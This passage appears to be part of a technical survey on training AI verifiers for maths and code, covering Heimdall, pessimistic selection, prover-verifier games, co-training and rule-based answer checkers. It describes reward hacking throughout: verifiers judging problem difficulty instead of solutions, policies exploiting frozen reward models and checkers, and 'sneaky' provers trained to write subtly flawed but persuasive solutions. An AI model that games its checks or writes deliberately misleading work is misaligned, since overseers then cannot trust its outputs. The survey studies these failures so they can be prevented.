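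Balancing the labels across the whole dataset doesn't prevent this. The example already has 8,000 correct and 8,000 incorrect solutions, but no single problem has both.

Such a verifier would be useless in practice because it gives every solution to a problem the same score. Using it for best-of-N selection would be no better than picking a solution at random, and using it as the reward in GRPO would give the policy no training signal.

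Shi and Jin therefore removed every problem for which they had sampled only correct or only wrong solutions. On each remaining problem, a verifier that ignores the solution must sometimes be wrong. But the filter weakens the shortcut without closing it. If a share p of a problem's solutions is correct, always giving the more common verdict is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

This is 50% when 8 of the 16 solutions are correct, but still 94% when 15 are. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem would keep it at 50% for every problem, but Shi and Jin only describe removing the extreme cases.

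They also trained a verifier without the filter. It was less accurate on AIME 2024, and the gap widened as training went on, though they show this only as a curve, without figures. The result fits their explanation that unfiltered data teaches the verifier to judge difficulty. It may also be that problems without contrasting solutions teach little about checking and take up training time. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how often each verifier approves wrong solutions to easy problems and rejects correct solutions to hard ones.

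*Variation in Verification* (2025) made a related measurement on 15 verifiers in three domains. The verifiers accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, but their success at rejecting wrong solutions did not vary systematically with difficulty. A verifier that judged only difficulty would have accepted far more wrong solutions on easy problems than on hard ones, so these verifiers were not judging by difficulty alone. They may have rejected more correct solutions to hard problems because they relied partly on difficulty, or because they failed to follow a difficult argument.

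The shortcut can also raise a verifier's score on a test set. When Shi and Jin sampled 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, two of the 30 problems had no correct solution and four had exactly one. On those six problems, a verifier that always answered 0 would be right at least 99.6% of the time. Heimdall's score of 96.0% is therefore weaker evidence of careful checking than it looks. A better test is whether Heimdall can pick the correct solution from several to the same problem, because knowing the problem's difficulty doesn't help with that.

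### Pessimistic selection

To choose an answer, Shi and Jin sample N solutions, check each one M times, and group the solutions by final answer. They then select the answer aᵢ with the highest value of

r(aᵢ) − α ln(NM) / (NᵢM + 1)

where r(aᵢ) is the average verdict on the solutions with that answer, Nᵢ is the number of those solutions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They call the rule Pessimistic Verification because it marks down answers that have had few checks. With α = 0, it picks the answer with the best average verdict. With a very large α, it becomes a majority vote.

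As an example, take 16 solutions with three different answers, four checks per solution and α = 0.1, the value used in the paper.

| Answer | Solutions | Checks that approved | Average verdict | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| B | 10 | 38 of 40 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| C | 5 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Answer A has the highest average, but that average comes from four checks of a single solution, so the rule picks B. If every solution had 16 checks and the averages stayed the same, A would score 0.967 and B 0.947, and the rule would pick A. The rule can therefore pick a rare answer over a common one, but only after enough checks.

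On AIME 2025, the model that wrote the solutions got 54.2% of problems right with one attempt. Majority voting over more solutions levelled off at 70%. Pessimistic selection reached 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, or 16,384 checks per problem. On one problem, Heimdall identified the only correct solution among the 256. Problem difficulty alone can't explain these results, so the verifier must have learned something about the solutions themselves.

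A perfect verifier would have reached 93.3%, or three more problems. Each of those three had only one correct solution among the 256, and all three required spatial reasoning, at which Heimdall's underlying model is weak. More checks would probably not have helped. A majority of 64 independent checks is almost always right if each check is right 70% of the time, but almost always wrong if each is right only 30% of the time. Shi and Jin attribute the errors left after 64 votes to this kind of bias. Some of these errors were on easier problems. On one that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

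### What Heimdall learned to check

Heimdall's written reasoning contains two kinds of check. In forward checking, it tests whether each step of the solution follows. In backward checking, it takes a result and tests it against the conditions of the problem. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a forward check would confirm that the left side factors into (x − 2)(x − 3), while a backward check would substitute x = 2 to confirm that 4 − 10 + 6 = 0.

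Shi and Jin give a longer example with a sequence of fractions that starts at 25/11. For the term after a/b, the solution gives the numerator as a² + b² − ab and the denominator as 3ab. Heimdall rederived these formulas from the sequence's definition, which is a forward check. It also used them to calculate early terms, starting with 471/825, and compared the results with the solution's later claims.

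Backward checking can confirm an answer without testing the argument for it. In this example, Heimdall's output mentioned some initial confusion in the explanation but still approved the solution. That was the right verdict, since the instructions were to judge only the final answer.

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so Shi and Jin changed Heimdall's instructions to have it verify every step. They chose ten recent olympiad problems, none in geometry, and had experts assess both the proofs and Heimdall's judgements. Heimdall accepted both of the correct proofs and found problems in seven of the eight flawed ones. Getting nine out of ten right is encouraging for a verifier trained only on problems with final answers, although a verifier that rejected every proof would have got eight right.

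Heimdall's written judgements are more informative. One proof, for a problem about hockey players voting for a captain, reached the required conclusion but wrongly assumed in its fourth step that each vote moves n places round the circle. Heimdall identified the faulty step and rejected the proof, although it recognised that the conclusion was true. The experts found it less reliable when a proof relied on an unstated assumption.

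Shi and Jin also ran Heimdall on 8,192 synthetic problem-solution pairs from NuminaMath, a public dataset. Heimdall confidently rejected nearly half of them. They checked ten of the pairs that it had rejected on all eight attempts, and agreed with the rejection every time. In one pair, none of the multiple-choice options was correct, and the solution had used a wrong value that happened to lead to one of those options.

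### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Heimdall's reward does not depend on whether its written critique is correct. Suppose a solution to the problem about Beth's cookies says "4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5". The solution mistakenly treats eight dozen cookies as eight cookies. A verifier that writes "8 ÷ 16 is 2, so the solution is incorrect" makes up an error and misses the real one, but it still earns the full reward of +1.

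In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier by rewarding scores close to those of human experts. They point out that the verifier could earn full reward by matching the experts' score for a flawed proof while describing problems that didn't exist, and they call this a critical vulnerability.

Final-answer labels also counted lucky solutions as correct, but a yes-or-no verdict is easier to get right by luck. A random guess is right one time in a thousand for an AIME answer and half the time for a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached correct maths answers through invalid reasoning, but often gave a flawed critique when they correctly picked the better of two responses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a setting where a program can score both a decision and the reasons cited for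 it. A reward for the decision alone ranked the worse of two texts higher 50.4% of the time, about as often as chance would.

A verifier's verdict can even contradict its explanation. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples from a model with no training as a verifier. In one, about a watch that loses time, the model's verdict on a wrong solution was "incorrect", but its feedback concluded that the final answer was "actually correct". Heimdall's reward would have treated this as a success because the verdict was right.

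How much this matters depends on how the verifier is used. Best-of-N selection uses only the verdict, and random guessing could not have produced Heimdall's results in choosing among solutions. The critique matters when a person relies on it or a model uses it to revise a solution. A verifier that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons may also fail to generalise to unfamiliar problems.

### Checking the critique

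One remedy is to compare the verifier's judgements with labels for individual steps. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM on critiques that a reasoning model wrote of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 2 chance of matching a single label for the whole solution, but only a 1 in 256 chance of matching all the labels in an eight-step solution.

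Khalifa and colleagues compared this filter with one that, as in GenRM, checks only the overall verdict. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on 65,000 critiques that passed the step filter clearly beat one trained on 128,000 that passed the verdict filter. Their 14-billion-parameter version, trained on only 1,000 critiques with about 8,000 step labels in total, outperformed a score-only model trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. It also beat that model outside maths, by 8% on graduate-level physics and 4.5% on code. Replacing the human labels with those that *Math-Shepherd* derived from sampled continuations gave very similar results on ProcessBench, so this approach can work with automatic labels.

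The filter doesn't test the explanation for each step, so a critique can correctly reject a step for the wrong reason and still pass. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM rejects one step, it becomes more likely to reject later steps that are correct.

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is the product of three terms:

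R = R(format) × R(score) × R(meta)

A correct score with a worthless critique therefore earns no reward. After this change, the critiques' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores were no more accurate than before, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect critiques that suited the meta-verifier rather than better ones. Experts labelled the critiques used to train the meta-verifier, which brings back some of the cost that automatic labels avoid.

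*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) extends the idea beyond maths by matching the individual points of a judge's rationale. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a fixed model to compare a critique with a list of points the critique should contain. If a listed point is that a multiplication is wrong, a critique that only calls the response "less detailed" doesn't match it.

A critique in a structured form can be checked by a rule instead of a model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, applied this to verifiers that judge whether an image matches a description. When it doesn't match, the verifier draws a box around the error. The reward is the area where this box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If two 10-by-10 boxes overlap by half, the reward is 50/150, or about 0.33.

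Scoring boxes with a fixed rule worked about as well as having a language model grade written explanations. On ViVerBench, a test of image verification, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and to 0.670 with graded explanations. Calculating the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per sample with boxes and 20.2 milliseconds with explanations. A fixed rule also removes the risk that the verifier learns to exploit a grading model's mistakes.

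The verifier could earn the reward for its box only after a correct verdict, so early in training it had little chance to learn where errors were. Treating the verdict and the box as separate tasks raised the score to 0.680. The gains are small, and some may come from the extra training itself, because the baseline is the model before that training. A box also shows where the error is but doesn't explain what is wrong.

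### Accuracy in 2026

Developers now often use this kind of reward to teach a model to judge its own work. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that models trained with RLVR often mistake their own wrong solutions for correct ones, and that the usual remedy is to train them on solving and verifying together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards the model when its judgement of its own solution matches the checker's label.

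Verifiers still make many mistakes on proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, each judged by experts. As in ProcessBench, a verifier's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and on invalid proofs. On verdicts alone, the best of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5, scored 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best at writing proofs but scored 54.4 as a verifier, because it accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones.

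Scores fell by an average of 9.0 points when the models' reasons also had to agree with the experts'. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with acceptable reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score under this stricter standard, at 65.1. A language model compared the explanations with the experts', and its decisions agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

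Kong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, rewarding its explanation as well as its verdict. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It scored 82.1 on verdicts alone, well above GPT-5.5 on the same held-out proofs. The labels came from about 2,000 expert annotations, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do with good labels, but it doesn't show how well automatic labels would work on proofs.

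Requiring unanimous approval reduces false positives, but a model can make the same mistake on every check. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad proofs that accepts a proof only if 16 checks approve it, eight from each of two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model. In an audit of 300 proofs, one version alone approved eight incorrect proofs on all eight of its checks, a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Adding the other version's eight checks eliminated six of these errors and cut the rate to 1.1%. Requiring only 14 of the 16 approvals raised the rate to 17% and let in one incorrect proof for every correct one it recovered.

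## Prover-verifier games: retraining the verifier on solutions made to fool it

Developers trained most of the verifiers described so far only once, but a policy in training may start to make mistakes that were not in the verifier's training data. In their prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier in rounds, using solutions that a sneaky prover had written to fool it.

### How a frozen verifier loses accuracy

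*Variation in Verification* also compared solutions by weaker and stronger models, and found that the stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards, report that the verifier's true negative rate (the share of wrong solutions it rejects) fell from 0.68 for a weak model's solutions to 0.17 for a strong model's.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes. If the weak model is wrong 70 times in 100 and the strong one 20 times, the verifier accepts about 22 wrong solutions from the weak model and 17 from the strong one. The number of accepted errors is similar, but the verifier barely distinguishes the strong model's wrong solutions from its right ones, so a policy can't learn much from using its scores as a reward.

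Strong models probably make more convincing errors, which would explain the result. They also fail mostly on hard problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often these verifiers rejected wrong solutions.

This evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. It compares different models, none of which had trained against the verifier, and the verifiers were prompted general-purpose models. A policy rewarded for the verifier's approval might find the verifier's weaknesses faster, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly.

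There is less evidence from reinforcement learning itself, but it supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper on PRIME, a co-training method described below, as finding that a process reward model trained beforehand and then frozen loses accuracy as the policy trains. In *Math-Shepherd*, a frozen verifier beat majority voting before reinforcement learning but did worse than majority voting afterwards. In another experiment, a policy learned to exploit a frozen answer-matching model. To address this problem, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) retrains the reward model on each new policy's outputs. It also keeps the next policy close to the one that produced those outputs, because the reward model may become inaccurate if the policy changes too much.

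### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a large model's solutions to be easy for a weaker judge to check. They defined this with two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1. Soundness means the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

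A verifier that approves everything meets the second half of the completeness condition but fails soundness, while one that rejects everything is sound but useless. No real model fully meets either condition, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks.

The helpful and sneaky provers are one language model with two prompts. For the sneaky role, the researchers prompt the model to write an otherwise detailed and coherent explanation with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Both the prover and the verifier come from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier is much smaller. In the main experiment, its pretraining used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and split the training problems in half between the prover and the verifier, so the two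 never trained on the same problem.

### What Theorem 1 assumes and proves

In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the provers then respond in whatever way maximizes their reward. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier has chosen with those responses in mind and no player gains by changing strategy. The verifier's loss is the average of its losses on helpful and sneaky solutions, each measured against the checker's label.

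The provers' reward has to satisfy two rules:

- A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher verifier score earns more.

By Theorem 1, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at such an equilibrium. For the first direction of the proof, suppose both conditions hold. The verifier's loss is then zero, and the helpful prover earns the maximum reward. The sneaky prover can't improve either, because every wrong solution scores 0 and a correct one would earn it less. No player gains by changing, so they are at an equilibrium.

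Suppose the players are at an equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it. Neither can happen at an equilibrium, because no player there can gain by switching.

The game includes a sneaky prover because the verifier's loss covers only the solutions that the provers write, while soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution they could write. The sneaky prover would find any wrong solution that the verifier approved, so the loss would cover that solution too.

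The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The provers must be able to represent any deterministic rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but language models sample their outputs and can represent only some rules. Every problem must have at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which may be impossible for a small model. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no guarantee that training finds an equilibrium efficiently. Because the labels cover only final answers, the theorem also allows a helpful prover that solves the problem about Beth's cookies with 4 + 2 = 6 and a verifier that approves.

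### A round of training

In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions labeled by the checker. It then stays fixed while the prover trains against it by reinforcement learning. The checker labels the new prover's solutions, which replace part of the verifier's data for the next round.

The prover and verifier start every round from the same initial weights, and only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changes. The mixture includes solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the reason must be the solutions it was trained on. Keeping the older solutions in the mixture also trains the verifier to reject tricks that the latest prover no longer uses.

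In practice, the verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If V(x, z) is its score for solution z to problem x, and z₁ is correct while z₂ is not, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31. Only the difference matters here, so a small extra penalty on V² keeps the scores centred near zero. The researchers had tried the cross-entropy loss in early experiments, and the two losses led to much the same results.

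### Working out the prover's reward

The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the batch's average score from the verifier's score for each solution. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it fits the prover's role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. All other solutions get a reward of −1, whether or not they fit the role.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.5. The table shows the reward each solution would get in either role.

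| Final answer | Verifier score | Score minus mean | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a smaller penalty for a persuasive wrong solution (−0.5) than for an unpersuasive correct one (−1). This breaks the theorem's rule that a solution fitting the prover's role, here a correct one, must always earn more than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose these values to make the prover prioritize persuasiveness.

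They also tried a reward that follows the rule, giving the verifier's score to solutions that fit the prover's role and a fixed penalty to all others. The results were worse, and the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed did not rise steadily from round to round. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles. Since most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are not, a verifier can then do well by recognising the style without checking the maths.

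To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It could do this easily throughout training with the fixed-penalty reward. With the reward in the table, it could separate them almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but only about as well as chance in the last. A verifier in the last round could therefore learn little from style. Relying on style is similar to Heimdall's difficulty shortcut, which let a verifier predict the label without examining the solution.

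### Were later verifiers harder to fool?

During training, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. But the two provers share weights, so training one might have held back the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers only to be sneaky. One used the reward in the table, one used the fixed-penalty reward, and a third was rewarded only for the verifier's score.

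The first two attacks counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The score-only attack counted as successful once the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. All three took more steps against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size could be fooled in round 0, but after that no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. Two of the attacks still worked until round 4 on verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size.

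Later verifiers were also better at choosing among the helpful prover's solutions. The test sets had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the improvement can't be due to the prover getting more problems right.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. A verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size made training unstable, and one prover filled its solutions with repeated statements that it would define "useful concepts". These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the researchers tuned the mixture of solutions for only one verifier size and reused it for the others.

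A verifier that survives 8,000 steps of these three attacks may still be unsound. All the attackers were models from the same family trained by reinforcement learning, and Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete. For example, they did not try attacks that use the verifier's weights.

The sneaky solutions also became more subtle. In a problem from round 0, John spends three hours on three exams, taking 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second. The sneaky solution makes three errors. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In round 3, a problem asks what each of two flatmates pays to paint 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution makes only one error, dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then correctly rounds 3.25 up to four gallons and charges each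 flatmate $100. The correct answer is three gallons and $75 each.

### Rewarding persuasiveness alone

In another version of the training, the prover isn't assigned a role, and its only reward is the verifier's score. This is close to ordinary training against a learned reward model, except that the researchers retrained the verifier after each round. They ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Then they added correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of the prover's training to the verifier's data.

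The prover generally needed more steps in later rounds before its accuracy collapsed. Medium-sized verifiers, between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's size, benefited most. The verifier can therefore improve somewhat even if the prover isn't explicitly told to deceive it, because a prover trained only to raise its score will eventually write persuasive wrong solutions, which the checker will label as wrong. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers, verifiers from later rounds were only sometimes more robust.

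### Tests with human readers

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They allowed 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers assigned solutions at random and gave each contractor a balance of correct and incorrect ones.

The comparison model was trained only on the checker's verdict, as in RLVR. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the untrained prover. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct.

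The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes only from an earlier pilot study. In the pilot, ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds, which might mean that the flaws were getting harder to spot or that the contractors were getting tired. The researchers warn of learning and fatigue effects. The pilot also tested the version that rewards only persuasiveness and found no significant change in the contractors' accuracy.

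The 45-second study avoided the ordering problem, but in each round it excluded about a third of the questions, those for which a prover's samples were all correct or all incorrect. It also measured quick judgements of grade-school maths, which may not predict how well people check harder work when they have time.

### The cost in accuracy, and a reply

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, where legibility means how easy a solution is to check. They suggested avoiding it by training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

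Kim and Lee first trained a solver for accuracy alone and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the reference answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. The verifier trains on both translators' outputs, labeled by the checker, with more weight on newer rounds. Kim and Lee prove a theorem like the original. Its equilibrium requires the translator to be faithful to the solver and the verifier to accept the translator's correct answers and reject all wrong ones, but it no longer requires every answer to be correct.

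A faithful translator might learn to make the solver's wrong answers persuasive. The training reward prevents this by changing sign when the solver is wrong, so a faithful translation that scores above average is penalized by the amount it exceeds the average.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the original kind of game | 22.3% |

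The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. It is less clear whether its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, but they ran no tests with people. Their 22.3% figure for the original game may also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easier to check. They point out that their prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which could have lowered its accuracy regardless of the game.

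### Co-training without deception

Most co-training methods have no sneaky role. The verifier's scores help train the policy, and the checker's verdicts on the policy's latest solutions train the verifier.

PRIME does this with a process reward model that needs no step labels. Its method of scoring steps comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines a solution's reward in terms of

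log [πθ(y) / πref(y)]

Here πθ(y) is the probability that the reward model assigns to solution y, and πref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. If the reward model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, that token contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Training the sum to predict the checker's verdict therefore also produces a score for every token. Adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve the results further.

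*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how PRIME uses these scores. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the checker marks each one correct or incorrect. PRIME keeps only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions and updates the reward model on their labels. The updated reward model then scores the tokens of those same solutions, and PRIME trains the policy on a combination of these scores and the checker's verdicts.

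*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, criticises PRIME for using a verifier that only outputs numbers. The paper argues that the solution fully determines this verifier's scores, which makes them easier to exploit, and that training the verifier to imitate labels limits how well it can reason. Tango's verifier writes a judgement of each step and then an overall verdict. Like Heimdall, it learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the checker's and 0 otherwise, plus a small reward for following the required format.

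The step judgements then become part of the policy's reward. In a five-step solution, each step the verifier approves adds 0.2 and each step it rejects subtracts 0.2. The reward also includes the checker's verdict on the final answer, so it never depends on the verifier alone.

Class imbalance nearly made this scheme fail. Early in training, the policy got most problems wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to write "incorrect" every time. To counter this, the researchers weighted each solution by the inverse square root of its class's size. With 90 wrong and 10 correct solutions, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions still carry 75% of the total weight, down from 90%.

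Compared with reinforcement learning on final answers alone, this training raised scores on five competition-maths benchmarks by a relative average of 25.5% and doubled accuracy on AIME 2025. The verifier also outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct at finding errors in the hardest parts of ProcessBench, although it was trained without step labels and no part of its reward depended on whether a step judgement was right. This is good evidence that outcome labels can teach a verifier something about steps, but it doesn't guarantee that every step reward is sound. The survey also warns that the common practice of adding up the rewards of later steps, which *RL Tango* follows, can magnify a process reward model's errors.

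### When accurate labels teach the wrong lesson

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge them, with unit tests as the checker. The model judges programs in pairs. When it scored them one by one, it often gave most of them top marks. On one problem, it gave 12 of 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow on large inputs. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose a correct one.

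In training, the model gives each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1, and the tests supply a label y of 0 or 1. The reward for judging is the average over the two programs of

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

A model that scores a passing program 0.9 and a failing one 0.1 earns 0.9. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet. Without the cut-off, a model could always earn 0.5 by giving every program 0.5, whether the program was good or bad.

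Training could also fail when both programs in a pair were wrong. An empty program fails every test and is easy to recognise as wrong, so the judge can score it near 0 and collect almost the full reward. Because the same model writes and judges the programs, it may drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong ones. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

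Every label in this loop is accurate, because an empty program is wrong, but the judge no longer learns from them to recognise plausible mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general risk that policies and evaluators adapt to one another while results on independent tests stall or get worse. The sneaky prover in the earlier game works against this, because it gets more reward for mistakes that are hard to detect.

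Singh and colleagues also directly tested whether fresh data helps. They trained one model to judge its own latest programs and another to judge programs that the original model had written before training began. When each model chose among its own solutions, the one trained on fresh programs did better on all three coding benchmarks. This supports co-training, but the test measures the quality of the chosen program, so part of the advantage may come from better writing rather than better judging. Learning to judge did seem to improve writing. With the same total number of samples in training, the co-trained model's first attempts were correct 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only to write.

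### What fresh labels can and cannot repair

New labels on the policy's current solutions correct the verifier where it disagrees with the checker, but they can't correct the checker's own errors. If the checker rejects 1/2 because the reference answer is 0.5, it will do so in every round, and the verifier will learn to reject a correct answer.

Retraining can worsen the effects of an exploitable error in the checker. Suppose the checker accepts any answer written in a certain format, and wrong solutions using that format grow from 1% to 30% of the policy's outputs over a few rounds. The checker labels them all "correct", so the retrained verifier would learn to treat the format as a sign of a good solution. Its measured accuracy could even rise, because researchers usually calculate accuracy with the same checker. Gupta and Joshi note that the PRIME paper calls exact answer matching unhackable,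 but their survey describes checkers that policies did exploit. Periodic access to a more trusted checker reduces this damage but doesn't always prevent it.

ChatGPT wrote the synthetic problems in the prover-verifier game, so some of their reference answers may be wrong, which could have introduced errors of this kind. But Kirchner and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic problems and verifiers trained on real ones.

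Retraining also requires problems that a checker can label. Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested only on grade-school maths. They expect training on a wider range of subjects to help a verifier judge solutions in subjects without labels, but they did not test this.

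## Matching answers to a key: rules and the models that replace them

Heimdall, PRIME and the verifiers in the prover-verifier game all learned from labels that a program produced by comparing final answers with a key. The comparison is easy when the answer is a plain number, as in the problem about Beth's cookies. Harder problems have answers such as fractions, intervals and formulas, which can be written correctly in many forms, and a checker that recognises only some of these forms will label correct solutions "incorrect". Developers have tried writing better rules and using a language model to compare the answers. Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while a model can learn to recognise more of them but may also accept nonsense.

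### How a rule-based checker works

The checker first extracts the final answer. The prompt usually tells the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker reads the contents of the box. Next, it normalises the answer by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces or alternative commands for the same fraction. It then compares the result with the reference answer. One of the checkers that Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined makes up to three comparisons:

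1. As text: it accepts the answer if the two strings are identical.
2. As numbers: it accepts the answer if the two values are close enough.
3. As symbols: it uses SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal.

If the reference answer is 1/3 and a solution ends with 12/36, the strings differ. A checker that can read fractions still accepts the answer, because both equal 0.333…. For formulas, symbolic comparison can show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 by simplifying their difference to zero.

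*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that rules rejected. In one, a problem asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle in radians and degrees, but the strings differ, the numbers are about 0.785 and 45, and the symbolic comparison also fails unless someone has written a rule for the degree sign. In another, the reference answer is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model gives the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

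### Configuration changes the labels

Xin measured how much the choice of rules matters. She took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. She then tested whether four checker setups would match each rewrite to the original. Every rejection is therefore a false negative, so nobody had to judge the answers. She scored each setup only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

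| Setup | Rewrites tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 95.2% |
| Text, then number, then symbol | 31,266 | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% |

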